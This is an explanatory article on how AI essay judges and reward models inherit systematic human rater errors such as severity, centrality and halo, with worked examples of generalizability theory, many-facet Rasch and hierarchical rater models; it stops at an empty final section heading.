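# Measuring which human rater errors an AI judge inherits

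## AI judges and the errors human raters make

An AI judge is a model that assigns scores or preferences to texts or other work. It may grade a school essay, rate a chatbot's reply or pick the better of two summaries. Many AI judges learn from human scores or preferences, and human raters make systematic errors. Some mark harshly, and some let one good quality influence how they judge everything else. Such patterns are called rater effects in psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and other qualities that nobody can observe directly. A rater effect is a systematic pattern in ratings that comes from the rater and not from the work.

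Suppose two raters score the same ten essays. They rank the essays identically, but rater B always scores one point lower than rater A. A developer trains a model on one score per essay, choosing A's or B's at random with equal probability and not recording which was used. Nothing in an essay's text reveals which rater its score came from. Given enough essays of this kind, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two raters' scores, half a point below A's and half a point above B's. If B had supplied 80% of the scores, the model's predictions for the same essays would be 0.8 points below A's.

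### How human ratings get into a judge

A scoring model learns most directly from raters, because developers train it to predict the scores people gave to pieces of work. Automated essay graders are the usual example. Even public datasets vary a good deal in how much information they include about the raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay graders, used both the ASAP essays, which come with separate scores from two trained raters, and a corpus of practice essays, which has one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them.

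Reward models learn from preferences. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes an early OpenAI project on summarising text. People compared pairs of machine-written summaries and chose the better one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the summarising model so that the reward model scored its summaries higher. An error in a reward model therefore has wider effects than an error in an essay grade, because training pushes another model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

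Another kind of AI judge is a general language model prompted with an essay, a rubric and a request for a score. It wasn't trained on scores from that exam's raters, but it has been exposed to human ratings indirectly. Developers use people's preferences to shape these models, and the models' pretraining text presumably includes many reviews and plenty of marked work. Outsiders can rarely trace this exposure.

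*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Of the twelve indicators on how developers acquire data, three concern new data made by people: its sources, the instructions the workers receive, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average score across all twelve was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the file behind Anthropic's score, quotes the company as saying that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic received no points on the three indicators on human-made data. It had published rater instructions in earlier research, but the scorers could not tell whether it still used them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an evaluation of Anthropic's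 public summary of that model's training data, concluded that the summary mostly describes the data at a high level.

### The rater effects, in small numbers

The top row below shows the scores that five hypothetical essays deserve, on a scale from 0 to 10. In practice nobody has these scores, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject. Each rater scores the essays in the order shown. Essays B and C are by second-language writers.

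| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Correlation with deserved scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deserved score | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5.0 | |
| Severe | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Central | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Idiosyncratic | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| Drifting | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Severe towards one group | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

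Severity is a tendency to score lower than others on the same work, and its opposite is leniency. The severe rater here takes a point off every score. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, an introduction to the statistical literature, reports that specialists generally regard severity as the most pervasive and damaging rater effect.

Centrality means overusing the middle of the scale. The central rater halves every essay's distance from 5, which raises the scores of weak essays and lowers those of strong ones. The average stays exactly right, so someone who checked only averages would miss the error.

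Idiosyncrasy is a rater's own pattern of liking or disliking particular works, after accounting for the rater's overall severity. The idiosyncratic rater gives essay D two points too many, perhaps because it is about the rater's favourite novel, and essay C two too few. With a single score per essay, this looks the same as carelessness. To tell them apart, the same rater would have to score D again, without remembering it, to show whether the extra points recur.

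Drift is change in a rater's behaviour over time. For example, a rater might mark the first three essays correctly and then mark later ones a point too harshly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests in which people may use AI, treats monitoring for drift as a routine part of running a rating programme. It also notes that evaluation frameworks hold automated scorers to similar standards, requiring evidence of their severity and fairness.

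Severity can also vary by group. The last rater in the table takes a point off only the second-language writers. Eckes calls this differential rater functioning, and it can also occur with a particular criterion or type of task. This rater has the same average as the drifting rater, and the same correlation to two decimal places. Telling the two apart requires knowing when each essay was scored and who wrote it.

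Halo is similarity among a rater's scores on distinct criteria beyond what the work warrants, so detecting it requires more than one score per essay. Suppose one essay deserves 8 for content and 4 for language, and another deserves 3 and 7. A rater who marks from a general impression might give the first essay 6 and 6, and the second 5 and 5. Both totals are right, but the scores no longer show that the first writer is stronger on content and the second on language.

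Similar scores across criteria can be correct. A writer with shaky grammar will often argue less clearly too, so the deserved scores for language and content tend to rise and fall together. Researchers call this overlap true halo, and call the part the rater adds illusory halo. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three possible causes of illusory halo from earlier work: a general impression spreads to every criterion, one striking feature such as neat handwriting dominates, or the rater never properly distinguished the criteria. An exam board can look for illusory halo by comparing ordinary raters with experts, but experts may show it too. It can also give each criterion to a different rater, but this costs more, and all the raters may still respond to the same striking feature.

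Eckes and Jin tried to detect halo statistically, using differences in difficulty between criteria. A rater who gives similar scores for language and content looks suspicious if high marks for language are much harder to earn, but a sound rater would often do the same if the two are about equally hard. In one set of essays from a German language exam, the method flagged three of 12 raters. But the model that allowed for halo fitted the data no better than the model without it, so the three flags justify little more than a closer look.

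### Why correlation misses severity

The severe and central rows of the table both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the deserved scores. This matters because studies of AI judges often report correlation with human scores as evidence that the judge works. For example, a human rater might give five other essays 6, 8, 5, 9 and 7, while an AI judge gives them 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4. Calculating the correlation starts with subtracting each rater's own average, 7 for the human and 4 for the judge, which leaves −1, 1, −2, 2 and 0 for both. The correlation is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 if the judge scored every essay lower or higher by any fixed amount. With a pass mark of 5, however, the human passes all five writers and the judge passes two.

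Statistics that measure agreement on the actual scores would catch this gap, but they would miss errors that the judge shares with its human raters. Eckes points out that raters can agree closely and score consistently and still be inaccurate. If a human rater is two points too harsh and the judge has learned to be two points too harsh as well, every measure of agreement between them can be perfect. Inherited errors are likely to follow this pattern, because the more completely a judge takes on its raters' severity, the better it agrees with them.

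### How large the errors are

*A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) analysed 38,910 essays from five years of Slovenia's national school-leaving exam. The 221 raters were secondary-school teachers who had attended training and worked from detailed criteria. Two raters scored each essay out of 50, and the final score was normally the average of the two scores. The analysis treats each score as the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's bias (severity or leniency), and random error, which is larger for some raters than for others.

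Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimate that with two raters, half of the essays are 2 or more points away from the score they deserve, and one in ten is 5 or more points away. Correcting for every rater's bias would reduce those figures only to 1.5 and 4, so most of the error comes from unreliability. With a single rater, the more relevant case for a training set that holds one score per essay, the median error is 3 points, or 2 after correction.

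The analysis is limited in two ways. It assumes that the biases of all the raters sum to zero, so the estimates could not show whether Slovenian teachers as a group marked too harshly. It also has only one error term per score, so "unreliability" includes idiosyncrasy as well as fatigue and slips. A model could in principle learn a rater's settled dislike of a certain style, because the style is in the text, but it could not learn slips.

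Raters' biases also partly persisted, with correlations between estimates from different years ranging from 0.37 to 0.55, even though the essay topic changed every year. The raters as a group showed no clear drift. Earlier studies that Zupanc and Štrumbelj review report conflicting results on drift over a few days and on the size of severity differences. In one study, the most lenient raters averaged almost 4 points higher than the most severe on a 30-point scale, while another found a difference of little practical importance.

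These results are for trained examiners, many of whom do the job for years. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that AI developers often rely instead on crowd workers, or on specialists hired by an annotation company for a temporary project, and that these pools may be smaller and less well trained. The quality scores they analysed from OpenAI's summarisation project came from only 15 raters, so a single unusual rater could affect the results far more than in a pool of 221. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, describes working conditions that include inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

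Some rater pools are large. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports, citing an internal document, that projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors. But a large pool does not guarantee careful rating. Contractors told Cox that colleagues had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work, and one who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst. These accounts are anonymous and do not establish how common the behaviour is. If a contractor does have a chatbot do the rating, the judge may inherit the chatbot's rating tendencies instead of the contractor's.

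### Resemblance and inheritance

An AI judge may make the same errors as its human raters, but this resemblance is easily confused with inheritance. The judge has inherited an error only if the ratings used to train it caused that error, so that different ratings would have produced a different one.

An AI judge can show centrality, the tendency to score towards the middle of the scale, without inheriting it from human raters. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical scoring, notes that several studies found this tendency in language models. Human raters show it too, but a scoring model that minimises squared error will stay near the average whenever the text gives little indication of the right score, even if every rater it learned from used the whole scale. Part of the pattern may also come from comparing scores with the average of a few raters. Zupanc and Štrumbelj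 warn that when researchers treat this average as the truth, they can find centrality in raters who have none, because some of the most extreme averages are extreme by chance.

Experimental evidence also suggests that a human-like bias can come from before the last stage of training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining (the long first stage, on large amounts of text) had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The experiment didn't measure rater effects or use ratings as training data, so it cannot show how much severity or halo a judge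 inherits. But it does mean that a judge's resemblance to human raters is only weak evidence that it inherited their errors, since people also wrote the pretraining text and the bias may well have come from them instead.

A judge can also inherit an error from its raters without showing it. For example, it might learn leniency from them, but if it is then prompted to mark strictly, the two effects could cancel and its average score would look right. The leniency would return if the prompt changed.

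In the example of raters A and B, we know the half-point error is inherited because the example specifies everything that went into the model. People who study a working judge usually have its scores, sometimes have human scores to compare them with, and seldom have a record of who rated what. From that data, they have to work out which of the raters' errors reached the judge and what evidence would show that the raters were the cause.

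## Two methods for separating raters from what they rate

Researchers have to estimate a rater's severity or tastes before they can ask whether a judge has inherited them. Comparing raters' average scores is not enough, because some raters get better work than others. Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) gives an example from a German writing exam. Two of the raters averaged 3.48 and 3.45 on a scale from 2 to 5, so they looked equally strict. But the first had received a weak batch of essays and the second a strong one. Eckes estimated that they would have averaged 3.94 and 3.15 on essays of average quality.

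Generalizability theory (G-theory) estimates how much raters as a group add to the variation in scores, and predicts how reliable the scores would be with more or fewer raters. The many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) estimates each rater's severity. The two methods use different equations and detect different rater effects.

### Generalizability theory

G-theory writes each score as a sum:

score = grand mean + work + rater + remainder

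The grand mean is the average of all the scores. The work term is the difference between a work's average and the grand mean, and the rater term is the difference between a rater's average and the grand mean. The remainder is the part of each score that these three don't explain. It contains the interaction between work and rater (this rater's particular liking for this work) and error, such as slips.

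Here two raters score three essays:

| | Essay P | Essay Q | Essay R | Rater's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Essay's average | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Rater 1 is a point more generous than average, and essay R is a point better than average, so the first three terms give 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 for rater 1's score on R. The actual score was 8, which leaves a remainder of +1. Rater 2's remainder on R is −1. The signs are reversed on Q, and both remainders are zero on P. So apart from their difference in severity, the raters agree about P but disagree about which of Q and R is better.

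A variance component is the variance of one of these terms in the population of works and raters that the sample came from. The squares of the six remainders above add up to 4. Only two of the six are free to vary, since the averages determine the rest, so the remainder's component is 4/2 = 2. The raters' averages, 6 and 4, have a variance of 2, but part of that comes from remainders that don't fully cancel out over only three essays. Subtracting that part, 2/3, leaves a rater component of 1.33. Similarly, the essays' averages have a variance of 3, and each is taken over two raters, so subtracting 2/2 leaves a work component of 2.

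This estimation step is called the G study, and it needs far more data than six scores, including enough raters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three language models. The estimated variance component for differences in severity between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Researchers can learn little from three models about how much models differ in general, even if those models rate many more texts.

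A D study then uses the components to predict the reliability of other designs. Take an invented G study with components of 0.50 for works, 0.10 for raters and 0.40 for the remainder. If n raters score every work and a developer averages their scores, two coefficients describe the result:

generalizability coefficient = work / (work + remainder/n)

dependability coefficient = work / (work + rater/n + remainder/n)

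| Raters per work | Generalizability (ranking) | Dependability (actual scores) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 | 0.50/1.00 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 | 0.50/0.625 = 0.80 |

The generalizability coefficient is used when only the ranking matters. It leaves out the rater component because a severe rater who scores every work lowers them all equally. The dependability coefficient is used when the score itself matters, as when it is compared with a pass mark. When different works go to different raters, as they do in many training sets, severity changes the ranking, so the generalizability coefficient is too high even for ranking.

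### Separating idiosyncrasy from error

The remainder of 0.40 mixes idiosyncrasy with error, and only repeat ratings by the same raters can separate the two. If the repeats showed that 0.25 is idiosyncrasy and 0.15 is error, having one rater score each work four times would be a poor substitute for having four raters. Averaging the four scores divides the error by four but doesn't reduce the rater's idiosyncrasy, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.25 + 0.0375) = 0.63, compared with 0.83 for four raters.

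Kishore's simulation has the same pattern. When one model rated the texts five times with the same prompt, repeating its preferences each time, its ratings agreed almost perfectly (a median of 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic). But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 when Kishore counted differences between models and between prompts as error.

A language model has no access to its earlier scores unless someone supplies them, whereas a person may remember theirs. *LLM Judges as Raters* could therefore have each judge score every essay at least three times. It attributed nearly twice as much variance to the judges' idiosyncrasies as to differences between repeated scores.

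The coefficients also depend on whether the raters are treated as a sample from a larger pool. If the four raters are the only ones of interest, their average taste becomes part of what the scores are meant to measure, and the coefficient rises from 0.83 to (0.50 + 0.0625)/(0.50 + 0.0625 + 0.0375) = 0.94. Kishore says such higher figures are legitimate only for a narrower claim about what this particular panel thinks. A judge trained on the four raters' average is trained to match the panel's opinion, including the tastes the raters share and the average of their individual tastes.

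### The many-facet Rasch model

The MFRM predicts the probability of each score. Its basic equation is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that the rater gives the score just below it. The natural logarithm of their ratio is in logits, as is every term on the right-hand side, so works, criteria and raters are all on a single scale. The threshold is the extra difficulty of getting score k instead of k − 1, and it is the same for every rater.

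With only two scores, fail and pass, there is one threshold, which the model sets to zero. If a work is 0.5 logits above the difficulty of the criterion and a lenient rater has a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The odds of passing are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so the probability of passing is 0.73. If the rater's severity is +0.5 instead, the right-hand side is zero and the probability is 0.50.

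The same difference in severity matters less for a work far from the borderline. If the work lies 3 logits above the criterion, its chance of passing is 0.97 with the lenient rater and 0.92 with the severe one. In G-theory, however, a severe rater takes the same number of points off every work. G-theory also treats the steps of a rating scale as equal. Niu, Bradley and colleagues object in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that the distance from "needs improvement" to "satisfactory" may be very different from the distance from "satisfactory" to "excellent". The MFRM allows unevenly spaced thresholds.

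The exam that Eckes analysed had 307 writers and 18 trained raters, and two raters scored each essay on three criteria. The raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, about a third as wide as the range of the writers' abilities. On essays of average quality, the most severe rater would have scored 1.23 points below the most lenient, which is more than one level on a four-level scale. Eckes also calculated a fair score for each writer, which is the score expected from a rater of average severity. One writer's actual average of 4.33 rounds to the second-highest level, while the fair score of 4.84 rounds to the highest.

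### Centrality, erratic scoring and unusual scores

The basic equation gives every rater the same thresholds, so it cannot represent a rater who overuses the middle of the scale. A common extension estimates thresholds separately for each rater. In the table below, two raters of zero severity score a good work, 1.5 logits above the criterion, on a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

| Thresholds | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 |
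| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and +1 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| −2.5 and +2.5 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The second rater's thresholds are further apart, so the middle score covers more of the quality scale and a good work seldom scores above it. For a poor work at −1.5 logits, the probabilities are the same with the high and low scores swapped. Wide spacing therefore indicates centrality. Estimating the spacing takes a lot of data. Eckes quotes a rule of thumb of at least ten ratings in every score category, which here means ten from each rater. That may be hard to reach for a central rater, who may hardly ever use the top and bottom categories.

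Fit statistics are a more general check that compares each score with the one the model predicts. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0 in the pass-or-fail example, the lenient rater's expected score is 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A pass is 0.6 standard deviations above the expected score and a fail is 1.6 below it, and the squares of these distances are 0.37 and 2.72. A rater who behaves as the model predicts will pass such works 73% of the time, which makes the average square exactly 1.

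An average well above 1 means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and one well below 1 means the rater is less erratic. Outfit is the plain average. Infit gives more weight to ratings whose outcome was uncertain, so one very unexpected score affects it less. Some researchers accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, while others prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

These statistics can be used to find raters who deserve a closer look, but they are a poor guide to what is wrong. A high value may come from idiosyncrasy, carelessness or some very odd essays. A low value may come from centrality, halo or two raters consulting each other before scoring. Eckes and Jin cite earlier work in which halo lowers the fit values when the criteria are about equally hard and raises them when the criteria differ in difficulty.

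An analyst can add an interaction term to the equation to test whether a rater treats a particular writer unusually generously or harshly. One of the exam's raters gave an essay 12 points over the three criteria, where the model predicted 9.1. The estimated interaction was 3.57 logits, with a standard error of 1.16. This is weak evidence of a preference, because it rests on three scores and the analysis checked 611 pairs of raters and writers. About 4% of those pairs had an interaction at least twice its standard error, which is roughly what chance would produce. The evidence for interactions between raters and criteria was stronger, with 10 of the 54 pairs (19%) reaching that threshold. Many of these raters were strict about one criterion and generous about another, so a single severity figure describes them badly.

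The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes this assumption and several others. Its model gives each rater separate thresholds and a multiplier for how closely the rater's scores follow quality. With a multiplier of 0.5, for example, the 0.73 chance of passing would fall to 0.62. The model also estimates how much each rater's severity varies from one work to the next. G-theory's interaction component averages this variation over all the raters, so one highly idiosyncratic rater can go unnoticed in an otherwise steady group. A further extension lets a score depend on the quality of the work the rater saw just before.

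### Halo in the residuals

A residual is the difference between an actual score and the one the model predicts. If a rater's scores for language and organisation tend to be higher than predicted on the same essays as their scores for content, the residuals for these criteria will correlate. *LLM Judges as Raters* measures halo by averaging the correlations over all pairs of criteria. The predictions account for each essay's overall quality, so the measure excludes the similarity that arises because good essays tend to be good in most respects.

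Correlating the residuals does not isolate halo completely. A rater who loves an essay may raise every score for it, and the residuals will then correlate even if the rater can tell the criteria apart. The correlations also depend heavily on which other raters are in the analysis. When *LLM Judges as Raters* analysed its trained human raters on their own, their residual correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. When it analysed the same kind of ratings together with those of the AI judges, the humans' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

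One likely explanation is that each essay had only two human raters. In an analysis of those two alone, a rater's general impression strongly affects the essay's estimated quality, so little of it remains in the residuals. Adding eleven AI judges weakens that effect, so the impression shows up as a departure from the prediction on every criterion. Residual halo figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar criteria and similar sets of raters.

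### Why raters must overlap

If raters 1 and 2 score one pile of essays and raters 3 and 4 score a separate pile, we can't tell whether raters 3 and 4 are strict and have good essays or are lenient and have weak ones, however many scores they give within their pile. Adding 1 logit to both the severity of raters 3 and 4 and the quality of every essay in their pile leaves the difference between quality and severity the same for every score, so the model's predictions don't change.

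A single essay scored by all four raters would remove the ambiguity, although the comparison would be imprecise. The link can also be indirect. If A and B share some essays, and B and C share others, the model can compare A with C. In the German exam, one rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. These 34 extra ratings, added to 614 ordinary ones, kept the dataset connected. Without them, the raters would have fallen into three groups, with no way to compare severity between them.

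Random assignment is a partial substitute for having several raters score the same work. If each rater scores a large random sample, the samples will have about the same average quality, so differences between raters' averages mostly reflect severity. Random assignment cannot separate a rater's idiosyncrasies from the quality of the work, though, because that takes at least two raters on the same piece.

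### The hierarchical rater model

Another problem with using the MFRM to measure a writer's ability is that the model treats each rating as new evidence about the writer. If a hundred people scored the same essay, the estimate of the writer's ability would look extremely precise, even though it rested on one piece of writing.

The hierarchical rater model, which *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) applied to scores for classroom teaching, avoids this by adding a step between a person's ability and the raters' scores. It assumes that each work has a true category on each criterion, which depends on the person's ability and the criterion's difficulty. It then describes how each rater's scores scatter around that category. Extra raters help to establish an essay's true category, but the model does not treat their scores as if they came from additional essays.

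Two numbers describe a rater. Bias is the average distance between the rater's scores and the true category, and variability is how widely the scores scatter. The probability of giving score k is proportional to:

exp(−(k − true category − bias)² / (2 × variability²))

For a work whose true category is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, three hypothetical raters would have these chances of giving each score:

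| Rater | Bias | Variability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Severe | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Erratic | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

A negative bias here means the rater is severe, whereas in the MFRM a severe rater has a positive value. The erratic rater's scores are right on average, but only 40% of them are correct.

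For pass-or-fail ratings, the second step needs only the probability that the rater passes a work that deserves to pass and the probability that the rater passes one that does not. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) derives a measure of a rater's capability that, for this model, equals the first probability minus the second. A rater who passes 90% of the deserving works and 20% of the others scores 0.7. A rater who passes everything or decides by tossing a coin scores zero.

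### What each method can detect

| Rater effect | G-theory | MFRM | Hierarchical rater model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | One variance for the whole group | An estimate for each rater, in logits | A bias for each rater, in score points |
| Centrality | Part of the work × rater interaction | Widely spaced thresholds, if each rater has their own | Mostly part of variability |
| Idiosyncrasy | The work × rater interaction, given repeated ratings | Interaction terms or poor fit | Part of variability |
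| Halo | Part of the work × rater interaction, if there are several criteria | Correlated residuals | No separate estimate |
| An error all raters share | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

G-theory counts centrality as part of the interaction because the size and direction of a central rater's error depend on the work. The hierarchical rater model gives each rater a single bias figure, which cannot capture an error that changes direction, so the model treats most of that error as scatter. More elaborate versions of all three methods can handle centrality better.

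G-theory is more useful to a developer who hasn't yet collected training scores, because a D study can show whether to pay for more raters or for more ratings from the same ones. Once the scores exist, the MFRM can identify the severe raters and adjust for them. Kishore notes that language testing researchers have long used the two together for these purposes. The MFRM works less well with AI judges that return nearly the same score every time, because its equation assumes some randomness, and these judges' fit values tend to be too low.

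### Errors that every rater shares

All of these methods identify a rater's errors by comparing that rater with others, so they cannot detect an error that every rater makes. As with the unconnected piles, adding 1 logit to every rater's severity and 1 logit to every work's quality leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the raters' average severity to zero, as in the Slovenian study. A uniformly harsh panel then gets the same severity estimates as a fair one. In G-theory, the shared harshness becomes part of the grand mean.

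Shared preferences are worse, because they make the scores look more reliable. In the example with components of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, suppose every rater rewards length equally, regardless of quality, and this accounts for 0.10 of the work component's 0.50. Real quality then accounts for only 0.40. With four raters, the generalizability coefficient is still 0.83, but the share of variance that reflects quality is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. If the raters stopped rewarding length, the scores would measure quality better, but the coefficient would fall to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

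Kishore built an error of this kind into the simulated data. All three models rewarded longer texts more than the simulated human raters did. The models' combined scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and neither the G study nor the usual agreement statistics revealed the problem. It showed up only when Kishore compared the length of each text with the gap between its model score and its human score. This worked because the human raters had no such preference. A judge that had fully inherited the preference from its raters would reward length as much as they did, leaving no gap to examine.

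On the German exam, for example, the two most severe raters gave identical final levels to 12 of the 20 essays they both scored, one of the highest rates among the 14 pairs that Eckes compared. Anyone who had only their scores would have concluded that they were accurate. Comparing them with the other raters revealed their severity, but there was no second panel to reveal an error shared by all 18. Female examinees also scored 0.66 logits higher than male examinees. Eckes found no individual rater who favoured either sex more than colleagues did, but a preference for women shared by all the raters would have had the same effect on the scores as better writing by women. The ratings alone could not distinguish between these explanations. Eckes accepted the difference as real because earlier research had found a small female advantage in verbal ability.

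The hierarchical rater model has the same limitation, because its "true" category is only the one that best explains the raters' scores after allowing for differences among them. Hardy, who studied models trained on human scores, similarly writes that if the raters are biased on average, the model will carry that bias.

Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings when there is reason to think a whole panel is harsh or lenient. This moves the zero point to the benchmark's standard, so any error in the benchmark carries over. Adding an AI judge to the analysis as another rater does not solve the problem either. If the judge learned its severity from the panel, the model will give it a severity of zero, which is the panel's average, and its fit will look normal.

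## Which rater errors training should pass on: the statistical argument

Developers usually fit a judge to texts and scores without telling it which rater gave which score. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, describes the dominant practice as merging the raters' scores into one "gold standard" per essay. We can use standard statistics to derive which rater effects a judge should learn from such data, but testing the derivation takes experiments on real scoring engines, such as those in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* (2018).

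### Learning the average rater

Suppose three essays look the same to a model, and raters gave them 6, 6 and 9. If the model predicts 6 for all three, its squared errors add up to 9. If it predicts the average, 7, they add up to 6, which is the lowest possible total for a single prediction. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, states the general rule that minimising squared error means estimating the average score given the essay. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also prove that a model fitted by least squares converges to the average over "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the model's inputs. The rater's identity is one of their examples.

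To see what that average contains, take the G-theory equation and separate idiosyncrasy from error:

score = grand mean + work + rater + idiosyncrasy + error

If raters get their essays at random, the text holds no clue to who scored it. The average score for a given text is then:

judge's score = grand mean + work + average rater term + average idiosyncrasy

Both averages weight each rater by the rater's share of the training scores. Error averages zero and drops out, so the judge inherits the weighted mean severity of its raters in full.

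An AI judge inherits the average of its raters' idiosyncrasies only as far as the essay text predicts it. Suppose one of four raters, who each score a quarter of the essays, gives two extra points to any essay that opens with a quotation. With enough such essays in the training set, the judge will add half a point to essays that open that way. But if the same rater marked one essay down because it mentioned a disliked former teacher, there may be no other essay that shows the pattern, so the judge can't learn it. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), reviewing earlier work in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, similarly report that systematic errors in training labels greatly affect learning algorithms, while random ones do much less harm.

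### How much severity gets through

Each rater contributes severity multiplied by share. If the raters are a random draw from a wider pool, these contributions are independent, and their variances add up:

variance of inherited severity = rater variance × sum of squared shares

The invented G study above had a rater variance of 0.10, which gives the following results.

| Who supplied the training scores | Sum of squared shares | Inherited variance | Standard deviation |
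| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| One rater with 60%, four with 10% each | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Four raters, equal shares | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Fifteen raters, equal shares | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Forty raters, equal shares | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The standard deviation shows how far a judge's overall standard would typically lie from the whole pool's if a developer repeatedly hired new raters and trained a new judge. A judge trained by four raters would typically be off by a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of quality itself, which is 0.71 in this example.

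The five raters in the second row give a worse result than four raters with equal shares, because one of the five gave 60% of the scores and dominates the average. The other four can do little to offset that rater's severity. A developer who reports only the number of raters omits how the scores were divided among them, which matters just as much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed summary-quality scores from 15 raters, but raters in a pool like that don't necessarily contribute equal shares.

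Having the same raters score more essays does not change the average severity that the judge learns from them. Going from 1,000 essays to 100,000 only gives the judge a more precise estimate of the panel's average. Having two of these raters score every essay does not change the severity either, because it halves the noise in each training score but leaves the expected score for a given text unchanged.

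Idiosyncrasy follows the same formula. With a variance of 0.25 per rater, the average idiosyncrasy on any one essay has a standard deviation of 0.25 for four raters and 0.08 for forty. These figures are upper limits on what the judge inherits, since it can learn only the predictable part. They matter more than the severity figures when the judge ranks essays, because severity shifts every essay's score by the same amount.

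### When the judge does not learn an average

The derivation depends on squared error, but many language-model judges are trained with a different loss. *REAL* (2026), which proposes a training method for such judges, points out that standard fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which treats all wrong numbers as equally wrong. A model trained this way learns a probability for each possible score, and its output depends on how the developer turns those probabilities into one number. *TRACT* (2025), another paper on training judges, explains that ordinary decoding minimises the number of wrong answers and so favours the most probable score, whereas the probability-weighted average minimises expected squared error.

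What the judge inherits depends on whether it predicts the average score or outputs the most probable one. When rater B supplied 80% of the scores in the opening example, a judge that predicted the average scored 0.8 points below A. A judge that outputs the most probable score would always give B's score, a full point below A's, so A would have no influence.

The same mechanism can make a model stricter than any of its raters. If 100 short answers look alike to a model and 40 of them received full credit, a model that outputs the likelier result will give full credit to none. This may be relevant to *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), which found that a machine-learning scorer was stricter than every human rater and a language model was more lenient than all of them. A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the scores being averaged,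 so if the strict scorer was trained on those raters' scores, something other than averaging must have added to its severity.

Developers also sometimes combine two raters' scores without averaging them. Uto notes that in the ASAP essay dataset, the official score on five of the eight prompts is the higher or the lower of the two raters' scores. With raters A and B, taking the higher score would pass on only A's standard, and taking the lower would pass on only B's.

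### When the text gives away the rater

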